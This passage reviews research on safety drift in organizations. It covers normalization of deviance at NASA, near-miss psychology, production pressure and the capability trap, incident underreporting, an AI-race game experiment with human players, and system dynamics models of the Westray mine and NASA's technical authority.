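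In one study from their second set, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. In these studies, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often because the situation felt less dangerous to them, not necessarily because they had lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Their extra confidence didn't come from a better estimate, so the result is hard to excuse as ordinary learning from experience.

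Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin followed up with studies of several hazards, including hurricanes and oil drilling. Their abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), reports that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes this as the difference between a "resilient" near miss, where good work seems to have prevented the accident, and a "vulnerable" one, where only luck did. The same event can be interpreted either way. If a ring eroded but its backup held, an engineer could be reassured that the backup works or alarmed that nothing else was left.

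The effect also appears outside student groups. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* covers research on floods and hurricanes in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agriculture students in Ireland, found that the 106 who had had a close call on a farm in the past year tended to rate the risks of farm work higher. A survey can't show which came first, and students who already worry about farm risks may be quicker to remember a close call. Still, it is much easier to interpret soot on a seal as proof that the system works than to interpret being nearly crushed by an animal that way.

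### Telling normalization from learning

Some standards are too strict. The first version of a rule usually reflects ignorance, and an organization that never relaxed its rules would waste effort it could put toward greater dangers. Sedlar and colleagues describe clinicians who skip steps because they think the steps are unnecessary or uncomfortable for patients, and some of these clinicians are surely right. As with Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals, a justified revision looks the same to an outsider as normalization of deviance.

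A workable test of a change is to ask whether the evidence for it would have looked different if the old standard had been right. One more safe flight fails this test because it would almost certainly have happened either way, with a 99 percent chance if the risk is 1 in 100 and a 99.999 percent chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000. A measurement of the safety margin usually passes, because a thin margin would have produced a different reading, and so it can justify a change long before 299 trials could. For example, safe landings show an airline only that a part has not passed its wear limit, so the airline has to check the part to learn how close it is.

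By the same test, an organization that is learning should also tighten the standard when results are worse than it predicted.

The O-ring decisions give a mixed result. The 1984 decision partly passes because engineers had calculated a maximum erosion depth and tested a ring with slightly more damage, and either the calculation or the test could have gone against them. But Feynman objected that their formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value. Erosion could therefore reach about 0.180 inch without anything unusual happening, though the laboratory test had gone only to 0.095 inch.

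In April 1985 an O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch to erosion. The nozzle joint has a different design, so this didn't strictly refute the earlier calculation, but the erosion was far worse than anyone had expected, and the backup ring was eroding too. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until someone solved the problem, but managers waived it before each flight. By then, it is very hard to describe NASA's handling of the erosion as learning.

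Barkett and colleagues suggest another check, based on timing. An organization that is learning should change its rules after new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should change them after competitive events. The check is useful when outsiders can see the dates of changes but not the evidence behind them. But it can mislead, because a company may hold good evidence for months and revise its rules only when a rival gives it a reason to hurry.

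Counting reported problems is less helpful. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley mapped the anomalies NASA recorded on shuttle missions and found that reports declined before both disasters. Dillon and colleagues think people had stopped reporting familiar problems. But reports would also have declined if engineers had fixed those problems, so someone would have to check whether the anomalies had stopped.

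### The loop and what breaks it

In system dynamics, normalization of deviance is a reinforcing loop. A larger exception gives people more experience of working outside the original standard without harm (plus). More of this experience lowers the risk they perceive (minus), and lower perceived risk leads them to allow a larger exception next time (minus). The loop is reinforcing because the product of the signs is positive. A later worked model quantifies a standard that moves with each exception.

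A balancing loop runs alongside the reinforcing loop. Larger exceptions raise the real risk, which eventually leads to harm, and harm makes people cautious again. But the feedback delay is long and unpredictable. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, an organization has about an even chance of flying 69 times without a loss, and the reinforcing loop can operate on each of those flights.

A disaster breaks the reinforcing loop, though not always for long. After Challenger, NASA set up databases to track anomalies, brought astronauts into launch decisions and promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle. Then it flew 87 missions without a loss. By the same formula, the upper bound on the risk of loss was still 3.4 percent per flight, so the record was compatible with losing a shuttle once in thirty flights. Vaughan writes that these successes revived the belief that the shuttle was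 a routine vehicle, which helped justify new cuts in safety staff.

Meanwhile NASA had also come to accept that insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. The designers had expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, NASA treated it as a maintenance matter. Foam came off on at least 30 missions. Only months before Columbia's last flight, NASA downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". On that last flight, a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry.

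Before the Challenger accident, worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found no such series about the foam before Columbia. An organization that waits for someone to object could have caught the O-ring problem and still missed the foam problem.

To break the loop without a disaster, an organization has to cut one of its links. It can keep harmless outcomes from lowering perceived risk by comparing each exception with the original standard and by asking after each near miss what would have happened with slightly worse luck. Design World describes research on NASA in which people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over other goals and when the project seemed more significant.

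The other link to break is between lower perceived risk and the next exception, which requires someone outside the project with the power to refuse exceptions. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for their budget and could not run their own tests, so they had little evidence with which to challenge the project's reassurances. The board that investigated Columbia recommended a separate technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. That should help in principle, but Vaughan notes that researchers know much less about organizations that have reversed such a decline than about those that have not.

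### Thirty-three studies

Researchers have since applied the concept to hospitals, oil rigs, railways, fire services and many other workplaces. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. From these they built a framework much like the loop above, in which people deviate, nothing bad happens, the risk comes to seem normal and they deviate again. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures strengthen the cycle, and responding early to warnings can interrupt it.

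Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers discussed production pressure, but only three discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on the energy and process industries. The reviewers suggest that healthcare workers may be less open about becoming used to risk because medicine puts so much weight on individual blame.

The review's 33 papers are weaker evidence that the process is common than their number suggests. Thirteen are conceptual articles that argue mainly from earlier writing, and seven rest on case studies, mostly of things that went wrong. Another eight analyse incident reports and malpractice claims or review other literature. Researchers interviewed or observed people themselves in only five. These include a study of rail drivers who met warning signals throughout some journeys and had largely stopped heeding them, and one of experienced pilots who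 had become used to flying in bad weather.

Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of the process in every industry examined. But the reviewers searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization" and discarded those that were not about it, so they were bound to find it in every industry they kept. The review shows that the concept helps people describe very different workplaces. It can't show how many workplaces have the problem or how often it ends in an accident. The reviewers themselves call their framework preliminary and untested.

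### A label for disasters

The objection that people recognize drift only in hindsight also applies to normalization of deviance, as Barkett and colleagues concede. If Challenger had landed safely and engineers had redesigned the joint the following year, textbooks might now present the 1985 waivers as sensible risk management. Vaughan says that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, and only two of the problems that NASA learned to live with ever destroyed a shuttle. A critic could reasonably conclude that accepting anomalies is usually fine.

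Evidence for the psychological link in the loop doesn't depend on hindsight about disasters. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments found a difference between people who had near-miss information and people who did not. But the experiments don't show that a whole organization will go on to make larger and larger exceptions.

As at Alaska Airlines, someone could have checked this before the accident. By the summer of 1985, the erosion measurements, the predicted maximum and the waivers already showed that NASA was still flying after its explanation had stopped matching the damage.

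A better answer would come from checking the anomalies that never caused an accident. After Columbia, NASA created an engineering centre to review recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless since the start of the shuttle programme, and to check whether those judgments were correct. Researchers could use the share that proved wrong to estimate how often normalization is dangerous, without waiting for another accident. Vaughan worried about whether the centre would have enough power to overturn the organization's long-settled judgments.

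## Production pressure and the feedback loops it sets off

Normalization of deviance explains how people come to accept an exception to a safety standard, but not why they keep needing one. A common reason is production pressure, meaning demands for output, speed or lower cost that compete with safety work for time, people and attention. Some of this pressure is explicit, such as a higher target or an order to work overtime. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) also counts frequent progress reviews and the seniority of the people who run them as production pressure. At one company in the study, a project manager had to report to his boss every hour until a late prototype met its specifications.

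### Workload, schedule pressure and competition

People use "production pressure" to mean at least three things. Workload is the amount of work relative to the staff available, schedule pressure comes from a deadline, and competitive pressure comes from what a rival does or might do.

Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development* measures the pressure on a software team by dividing the person-months of work left before a release by the person-months available. If ten testers have six months for 60 person-months of safety testing, the ratio is 1. Adding 30 person-months of tests raises it to 1.5, and so does moving the release two months earlier. Five more testers would bring the ratio back to 1 in either case. But if one test takes five months regardless of how many people run it, hiring more testers won't fit it into the four-month schedule.

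Competition affects both parts of the ratio of work to available time, because a rival's new features add work and its release dates shorten the schedule. A company can hire testers or move its own deadline, but it can't control when its rival releases.

### When success makes safety work look unnecessary

Marais and Leveson describe how a good safety record can lead to complacency. More oversight brings more training and inspection (plus), which lower the risk (minus), and the accident rate falls with the risk (plus). As accidents become rare, people object more to the cost of oversight (minus), and managers cut it (minus). This balancing loop overcorrects because the savings appear in this year's budget, while the extra accidents may take years to appear, and by then few people connect them with the cut.

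NASA's safety programme has eroded more than once. After a launch pad fire in 1967, NASA built one of the best safety programmes of its time. It later cut the programme back, believing that routine flights needed less of it, and in 1986 the Rogers Commission described a "silent safety program". NASA then reorganized its safety offices and gave them a more senior head, but many of the same weaknesses were evident after the loss of Columbia in 2003.

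Cutting safety work after a success is sometimes right. If engineers have replaced a toxic chemical with a harmless one, the people who monitored the toxic one can do other work. But if inspectors find and fix forty faults a month, the low accident rate depends on their work, and accidents will probably rise soon after it is cut. The accident rate looks the same in both cases, so a manager should ask how many faults the inspectors still find. Marais and Leveson similarly recommend setting oversight by the long-term trend in risk instead of waiting for accidents.

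Safety goals can also erode before a safety programme has had time to work. Its costs come before its results, so managers under pressure are tempted to lower the goal, and each reduction makes the next one easier. They can instead keep the goal but postpone the deadline. For example, a team can promise to fix a problem "before the next release" and then postpone the fix at every release without ever dropping the promise. Marais and Leveson advise tying goals to an outside standard, which makes changes to them harder to hide.

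### Shortcuts and the capability trap

A manager whose team is behind can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve how they work. Repenning and Sterman treat the second option as an investment in a stock they call capability, which includes well-maintained equipment, good tools and sound procedures. This stock grows with time spent on improvement and shrinks through wear and obsolescence.

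A shortfall in output sets off two feedback loops. In the first, a larger shortfall increases pressure, so people spend less time on improvement and more on production. This raises output and reduces the shortfall. The loop is balancing and works within days. In the second, less time on improvement reduces capability, which lowers output and increases the shortfall. This loop is reinforcing and much slower. The delay is a few months for a simple machining process and can be several years for product development.

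In an illustrative example, each member of a safety team spends 30 hours a week running tests and 10 hours improving the team's tools. The team's capability starts at 1. Each month it loses 5 percent of its value and gains 0.005 for each weekly hour of improvement, so ten hours keep it level. Weekly output is testing hours multiplied by capability. As a deadline approaches, the team cuts improvement to four hours a week.

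| Months after the cut | Capability | Tests per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.00 | 30 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 33 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 30 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 26 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 21 |

For six months the shortcut looks like a success. If the manager reverses it after a year, output immediately falls from 26 to 22, because fewer hours go into testing, and it takes more than fourteen months to get back to 26. Anyone who judged her by quarterly output would conclude that reversing the shortcut was the mistake. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

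Shortcuts also raise later targets by misleading managers about what pressure achieves. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager needs six more productive hours per person each week and applies pressure to get them. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees only the six-hour gain and concludes that people had been slacking. The manager therefore overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three and is likely to set a higher target next time.

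The best evidence for the trap comes from chemical plants. In 1991 Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Years of cost cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their time on breakdowns. Du Pont then taught staff about the trap with a simulation game and increased planned maintenance. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that joined the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. Repenning and Sterman mention no random assignment, so better-run plants may have joined first.

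BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures instead of 12, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. Lima had no comparison plant, but the temporary rise in costs is what the theory predicts. One team there took two weeks and $5,000 to stop butane being burned wastefully, a fix its members had known how to make for eight years.

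### Firefighting across releases

Firefighting is urgent work on problems that have already appeared. When more problems appear, managers move more people to firefighting (plus). That leaves fewer people for prevention (minus), and less prevention means more problems later (minus), so the loop is reinforcing. In software, those later problems often take at least one release to appear. Promotion decisions can strengthen the loop, because a company is more likely to notice someone who rescues a failing project than someone whose project never needed rescuing.

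Rahmandad studied two products at one large software company. The team behind the first, about 150 people, spent 30 to 50 percent of its resources on urgent fixes for individual customers. The other team had more than 80 people and spent less than 10 percent. To explain how they could end up so far apart, he built a simulation around this equation:

features released = people × productivity × (1 − error rate × share of errors that testing catches)

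In one of his settings, 40 percent of features contain an error and testing catches 90 percent of the errors, so 64 percent of the work passes. By one estimate he cites, software engineers can work up to 40 percent faster under pressure. If their error rate rises to 60 percent as a result, only 46 percent of the work passes, and output is almost unchanged (1.4 × 0.46 ≈ 0.64). If the error rate rises further, pressure reduces output, which puts the team further behind and adds to the pressure.

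The simulated team normally receives six feature requests a month. It catches up after four months at ten requests a month, but it never recovers from four months at 13, even though demand then returns to six. The exact threshold depends on the curves Rahmandad assumed.

The equation also shows why a team might be tempted to test less. If testing catches only half of the errors, 80 of every 100 features pass instead of 64. The team appears to be a quarter more productive, but it still delivers 60 sound features. The number of defective ones rises from 4 to 20, and customers will find them later.

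Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, call a related mistake the adaptation trap. A manager looks for the best workload by raising it gradually and watching output. This is a sensible experiment, except that the defects from each increase come back to the team only after release. By then, the workload is already more than the team can sustain.

Frequent releases could ease or worsen this trap. Rahmandad finds that the trap deepens when defects take longer to return and when managers adjust the workload faster. Short release intervals help with defects that users notice at once, but they also give managers more chances to raise the workload. They do little for problems that take a fixed time to surface. If users need a year to discover a model's dangerous ability, a company that releases every two months will have released six more models by then.

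Rahmandad built the model from these two products, so reproducing their histories is not an independent test of it. The struggling product had also been through several acquisitions and mergers, which may explain some of its trouble.

### Blame and the missing reports

After an incident, managers often discipline someone. More incidents bring more blame (plus), which makes people report less (minus). With fewer reports, engineers repair fewer hazards (plus), and fewer repairs lead to more incidents (minus), so the loop is reinforcing. People may stop reporting within days, but an unrepaired hazard can take years to cause harm.

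Official safety figures can improve while incidents increase. Suppose a plant has 50 incidents a year and staff report 80 percent of them, giving an official count of 40. After a few dismissals, incidents rise by 20 percent to 60, but staff report only 40 percent of them. The official count falls to 24, so the plant appears 40 percent safer.

Marais and Leveson cite a case in which the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions and later withdrew it. Reports tripled when immunity was granted and fell to half their original number when it was withdrawn. The number of actual near-collisions is very unlikely to have changed that much, so most of the difference must have come from pilots' willingness to report.

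Rewards can discourage workers from reporting incidents just as punishment can, for example when a company gives bonuses to those with the fewest reported incidents. At the companies Repenning and Sterman studied, fear of managers was enough to make people hide problems. Engineers at one of them called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid known defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first.

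A rise in incident reports after a company stops blaming people is often a sign of learning. Checking this requires comparing the reports with a count that doesn't depend on voluntary reporting, such as one from automatic logs or a random audit.

### A rock fall in Tasmania

Goh, Love and colleagues (2012), in *Organizational Accidents*, applied system dynamics to a fatal rock fall in Tasmania. Their model links production pressure to the risk people will tolerate, the safety margin they perceive and the effort they put into protection. They found that a strong focus on production can start a vicious cycle in which people's perception of risk deteriorates. In a mine, for example, pressure for more ore might lead managers to accept work under less stable rock. Each shift without an accident would then make the next risk easier to accept, as each safe flight did at NASA.

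Marais and Leveson also found that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. In one of their examples, an Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. The engineers were so confident in the backup that they did not examine the wiring of the indicator light, which showed only that the first valve had power. One day the first valve stayed shut while the light indicated that it was open, so the operator left the backup closed and the system exploded.

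The mine may have been Beaconsfield, where a rock fall killed Larry Knight in April 2006 and trapped two other miners for a fortnight. But Quinlan (2021), in a talk on mine disasters, also lists rock falls at two other Tasmanian mines between 2000 and 2003. Whichever mine it was, the Beaconsfield inquest shows how hard it is to confirm such a loop. According to RNZ's *Mine criticised but not to blame for death* (2009), the coroner found that the company should have carried out a thorough risk assessment after a seismic event six months earlier, but did not. The Canberra Times' *Survivor criticises Beaconsfield finding* adds that the operator had ignored expert advice and the warning from two earlier rock falls in the same part of the mine. Yet the coroner ruled that nobody could have foreseen the fatal fall, and did not find that anyone had directly contributed to the death.

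These findings fit the idea that the company's perceived margin stayed wide after events that should have narrowed it. They don't show that production pressure was the reason, since managers may have disagreed with the experts about the rock. Stronger evidence would be a record of managers rejecting a precaution because it would reduce ore production. An inquest can examine only what happened, whereas a simulation can vary production demand while holding everything else fixed, as *A system dynamics approach in modeling organizational tradeoffs in safety management* (Boukas and Kontogiannis, 2019) does for mining.

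### When one company's speed becomes another's deadline

Competition adds a reinforcing loop that, unlike the earlier ones, runs between organizations. When one company releases sooner, its rival fears falling behind (plus) and shortens its own schedule (plus), which puts pressure on the first company (plus). The delay is only as long as the rival takes to react.

How far release intervals shrink depends on how strongly each company responds to the other. If both start with a release every six months and take turns undercutting the other's interval by 10 percent, the interval falls below three months after seven cuts. If each only matches the other, both settle at the pace of the faster one.

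*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed how 338 people, recruited online and paired with strangers, behaved in such a race. Each person played a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever got further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

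Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings by choosing Unsafe. If they had chosen it in every round, their chance of losing everything they had earned in the race was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower if they had chosen it in fewer rounds. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. The table compares this with what each would earn on average if both always chose Unsafe, and shows how often players actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

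| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 7 | 56.4% |

At the lowest risk, racing left both players slightly better off than restraint. At the higher risks, it left them far worse off, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 90 and 60 percent groups differed by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation.

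The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, as the loop between competitors predicts. That would raise an even chance to about 70 percent. But the effect was smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a model that allowed for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

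The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The opposite pattern appears only in regressions that let the effect of position vary with both players' previous choices, and it is significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113).

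Every group also faced a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. A short game between strangers for a few pounds leaves out colleagues, regulators, customers and harm to anyone else. It shows that people will take a risk that is bad for both players when it helps them win, but not how often an AI company would. Accounts from the companies' own staff are more direct evidence of that.

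### When the opposing loops are stronger

Unsafe work can also be expensive for the company that does it. Rahmandad lists repairs, warranty claims, lawsuits, lost revenue and damage to the brand. Each can form a balancing loop, in which shortcuts cause failures (plus), failures cost money (plus), and the cost discourages further shortcuts (minus). Whether this loop is stronger than production pressure depends on who pays, how soon, and how managers respond.

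Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose skipping a test earns a company an extra $1 million but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so skipping the test costs society more than the company gains. But a company worth $500 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 and skipping the test is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could change this if the insurer charged more for skipped tests. A fine for skipping the test could too, and it would arrive sooner than a lawsuit.

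Customers are good at punishing failures that are frequent and easy to see. At Lima, more reliable equipment cost $320,000 and was worth an estimated $43 million a year. They are much less able to punish a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, or harm that falls on someone else. Lost sales can even make a product worse, because companies often give the most staff to the products that sell best, so a poor product may lose the people who could have improved it. Lost sales improve safety only if managers respond by adding time or staff rather than pressure.

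Reputation has a similar weakness, because it depends on what outsiders know. If blame has stopped people from reporting incidents, a company's reputation may improve as its safety declines. Reputation is a stronger restraint when regulators, journalists or independent testers can get information the company doesn't control.

Professional norms can work quickly, since an engineer can refuse to approve a product before anyone is hurt. But norms adapt to pressure too. Rahmandad expects teams that get used to firefighting to start treating low-quality work as normal, and in the "liars' club" concealment had plainly become the norm. Norms are more likely to hold if people can refuse or report without being punished, as the pilots' reports suggest, and if the standard comes from outside the company.

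A company that slows down to be careful may lose to a rival that doesn't. Minimum standards that bind a whole industry, such as those for nuclear power, reduce this disadvantage. They matter most to a company already in the capability trap, because its performance will get worse before it gets better. Lima's managers accepted six months of higher costs because the simulation game had prepared them for it. A company that expects its rival to release next month may feel unable to wait that long.

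## What simulations of safety drift have found

The game that prepared Lima's managers for six months of higher costs was a simulation of plant maintenance. Researchers have built similar simulations of safety drift, but many of their equations and parameters are educated guesses. How reliable a result is depends largely on where its model's equations and parameters came from.

### Rasmussen's diagram as equations

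In *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears wrote the pressures in Rasmussen's diagram as equations. They report that, in a variety of scenarios, the equations produced the behaviour he described. Pressure for better performance moves the limit of what the organization accepts, until the organization is "flirting with the margin" and runs a very high risk of catastrophe.

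An example much simpler than a full model shows how this can happen. As in the earlier example, the accepted limit starts 40 units inside the real safety boundary, and the organization works another 10 units inside that limit. After each year without an accident, the distance between the accepted limit and the real boundary shrinks by a fifth. After an accident, managers move the limit back to where it started.

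| Years without an accident | Accepted limit to real boundary | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 26 | 36 |
| 5 | 13 | 23 |
| 9 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 |

If the worst week of each year takes the organization 15 units closer to the boundary than usual, it goes ten years without an accident, because the margin after nine years is still just over 15. In the eleventh year the worst week causes an accident, the limit moves back, and the cycle starts again. This long, quiet decline followed by a disaster is the reference mode for drift. It follows directly from the two rules about how the limit moves, so reproducing it is not evidence that any real organization follows those rules.

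In a simulation, the modeller knows exactly where the safety boundary is, but measuring the distance to it in a real organization is much harder. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) gives two reasons for this difficulty in software. First, many of the most useful measurements, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a total, so one share can rise only if another falls. Standard anomaly detection methods can then confuse a safe trade-off with growing risk. Second, software changes so often that a model of it may be out of date before a rare accident can test it.

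### Production pressure at the Westray mine

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, Canada, and killed 26 miners. The mine had been operating for about a year. A local power company had agreed to pay for up to 275,000 tonnes of coal a year whether or not it needed the coal, but owed nothing for coal the mine failed to deliver. In *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster*, Cooke (2001) asked whether managers' drive to produce under this contract could have led to the explosion.

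The model's main stocks are the mine's capacity, its order backlog, the number of miners and their experience, and the commitment to safety of managers and of miners. The most important loop begins with an incident such as a roof fall. Incidents reduce the mine's capacity, which increases the order backlog. A larger backlog makes managers push harder for production, which weakens their commitment to safety and leads to more incidents. The loop is reinforcing because incidents lead to further incidents. Several balancing loops oppose it. For example, incidents also make managers and miners more careful, and managers hire more miners and invest in the mine when production falls short.

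Cooke took the structure from the public inquiry and two books about the disaster, and set the contract at 5,500 tonnes a week. He used values typical of industry for some of the delays. He had no data for many of the human reactions, so he assumed they followed a simple mathematical form called a power law.

| Scenario | Normal incidents per week | Capacity lost per incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
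| Ordinary losses | 1 | 1% | The order backlog is back to normal within two years |
| High losses | 4 | 5% | Capacity falls to a third within a year, and incidents grow exponentially |
| High losses, with safety largely shielded from production pressure | 4 | 5% | Capacity still collapses, but incidents stay under control |

In Cooke's simulation, a mine with ordinary losses loses about 1 percent of its capacity each week, which managers can replace. With high losses, it initially loses 20 percent a week, while new capacity takes about a year to add. Managers hire more miners to catch up, but the recruits have half the experience of the original workforce, so the mine needs even more of them. As a result, more people are underground when it explodes. Cooke thinks the inquiry's evidence suggests that this happened at Westray.

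In the third scenario, Cooke weakened only the link between production pressure and managers' commitment to safety. He modeled this link as a power law, whose exponent sets its strength. With an exponent of 0.4, which Cooke calls reasonable for these relationships, doubling the pressure would cut commitment by about 24 percent. With 0.01, the value he used in this scenario, it would cut commitment by less than 1 percent. With 0.3, incidents no longer grew without limit, but they swung between 15 and 50 a week, so the mine would still be very dangerous. The simulated outcome depends heavily on this exponent, which nobody measured at Westray.

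In Cooke's simulation of the Westray mine, protecting safety does not save the business. The mine takes about thirty years to recover its capacity, and Cooke expects that its owners would have closed it long before then. He concludes that Westray could have failed economically without killing anyone.

The checks on the model mostly tested its plausibility. Cooke ran it under extreme conditions, such as a mine that opens with one miner, and found that it generally behaved sensibly. When he asked his management students at the University of Calgary to explain the disaster, they usually gave similar causes, but students who have read the same case may simply share its interpretation. Cooke also names a rival explanation, that the coal seam was so unstable and full of methane that managers' commitment could not have prevented an explosion. The model has no variable for geology. It also has no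 way for the company to investigate an incident and change its methods, which limits how well it can represent an organization that learns. Cooke suggests adding this later.

### NASA after Columbia

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, a group of senior engineers with power over safety decisions and protection from budget and schedule pressure. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) asked whether the authority would last.

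Leveson and her colleagues began with a simple model of the shuttle programme, in which success led to complacency and complacency led to cuts in safety work. Risk rose and fell in long cycles in the model, so they concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme seemed to be doing best. They then built a larger model with nine linked parts, including launch rate, the shuttles' age, safety staffing and how NASA investigates incidents. They based its structure on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews with current and former employees, accident reports and books.

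The central reinforcing loop concerns the authority's reputation. A credible authority attracts excellent engineers, whose work makes it more credible. The loop can also run in reverse, because good engineers avoid an office that nobody listens to.

Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times, varying the settings for the new authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority's effectiveness rose quickly, declined somewhat as people grew complacent, and then stabilized. In the rest, it rose briefly and then collapsed. Accidents then brought more money for safety, but the authority had lost too much credibility to use it, and overwhelmed staff issued many waivers so that flights could continue.

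Under these assumptions, the runs show that moderate differences in how NASA set up the authority could lead to very different results. The three-quarters figure isn't an estimate of the authority's real chance of success, because the modellers chose the range of 30 percent and a wider one could have given a different share. In a successful run that they describe in detail, a serious incident or accident occurs around month 850, about 71 years after the start, whereas the real shuttle flew for thirty years.

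The model also had a tipping point in contracting. NASA could hand more work to contractors with little change in risk until it no longer had the capacity to oversee them and combine their work, after which risk rose steeply. A manager who increased contracting in small steps would see reassuring results at nearly every step.

Dulac and colleagues tested the parts of the model separately before joining them. For instance, the part that allocates safety resources should give a constant level if nothing outside it changes, and it did. Such tests catch errors in the equations but can't show that NASA works the way the equations assume.

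A later NASA model used more data. Dulac, Owens and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, studied the programme to build new spacecraft for the Moon and Mars. They interviewed 44 people over three months and used public figures on budgets, hiring, age and experience to set up and calibrate the part of the model that tracks technical staff. They then varied how strongly managers reacted when work fell behind:

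pressure = *K* × (planned progress − actual progress)

The simulations varied *K* from 0 to 10, and varied the response to late safety analyses in the same way. The strongest schedule pressure changed the completion date by less than 2 percent but made the spacecraft much less safe. Giving safety analyses high priority made the spacecraft safer and cheaper, because engineers received the results in time to use them and had less to redo. Combining low safety priority with high schedule pressure could also reduce costs, but it made the spacecraft unsafe.

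The staffing and budget figures can't confirm the finding that schedule pressure gains so little time, because they don't measure how pressure affects the quality of an engineer's work. The model relies on interviews and earlier research for that effect. Schedule pressure was one of the most common themes in the interviews, and one manager said everyone was alert to it because of Columbia and Challenger. The finding may therefore partly reflect what the interviewees already believed.

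### When learning from incidents isn't enough

In one of Cooke's tests, a mine starts with a single miner and never has an incident. Its managers therefore see no reason to provide much training, and they end up needing 85 miners. When the test includes an occasional incident, the managers train people properly and need only 69.

Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, modeled this problem in a generic workplace. They based the model's causal links on research into safety attitudes and organizational learning, and did not fit it to a particular company. In the model, tasks arrive and form a backlog. Workers under pressure skip safety procedures, which saves time but causes more incidents. If incidents exceed an acceptable rate, managers enforce the rules.

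In the first runs, the number of new tasks rose permanently by 5 percent. Workers' concern for their own safety was too weak to bring incidents back down. Once Lyneis and Madnick added enforcement by managers, incidents returned almost to their starting level, and the company hired people to do the extra work. Taken alone, this result suggests that enforcement is enough.

In the next simulation, the number of tasks varied at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percent and no change in the average. Safety held up until around month 20, when a run of busy weeks started a slow decline that enforcement couldn't fully reverse. The organization ended up less safe than it had been after the permanent increase in tasks, even though it had less to do on average.

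The cause is how the company sets staffing levels. Suppose a task takes 10 hours with every safety step, and 500 tasks arrive in a normal month, requiring 5,000 hours of work. In a busy month with 525 tasks, people skip some steps and finish each task in 9.5 hours, which takes just under 5,000 hours in total. If planners now treat 9.5 hours as the normal time, they will provide only 4,750 hours for the next ordinary month, and people will no longer have time to follow every step. This shortage is obvious when work increases permanently, but not when the increases are small and temporary.

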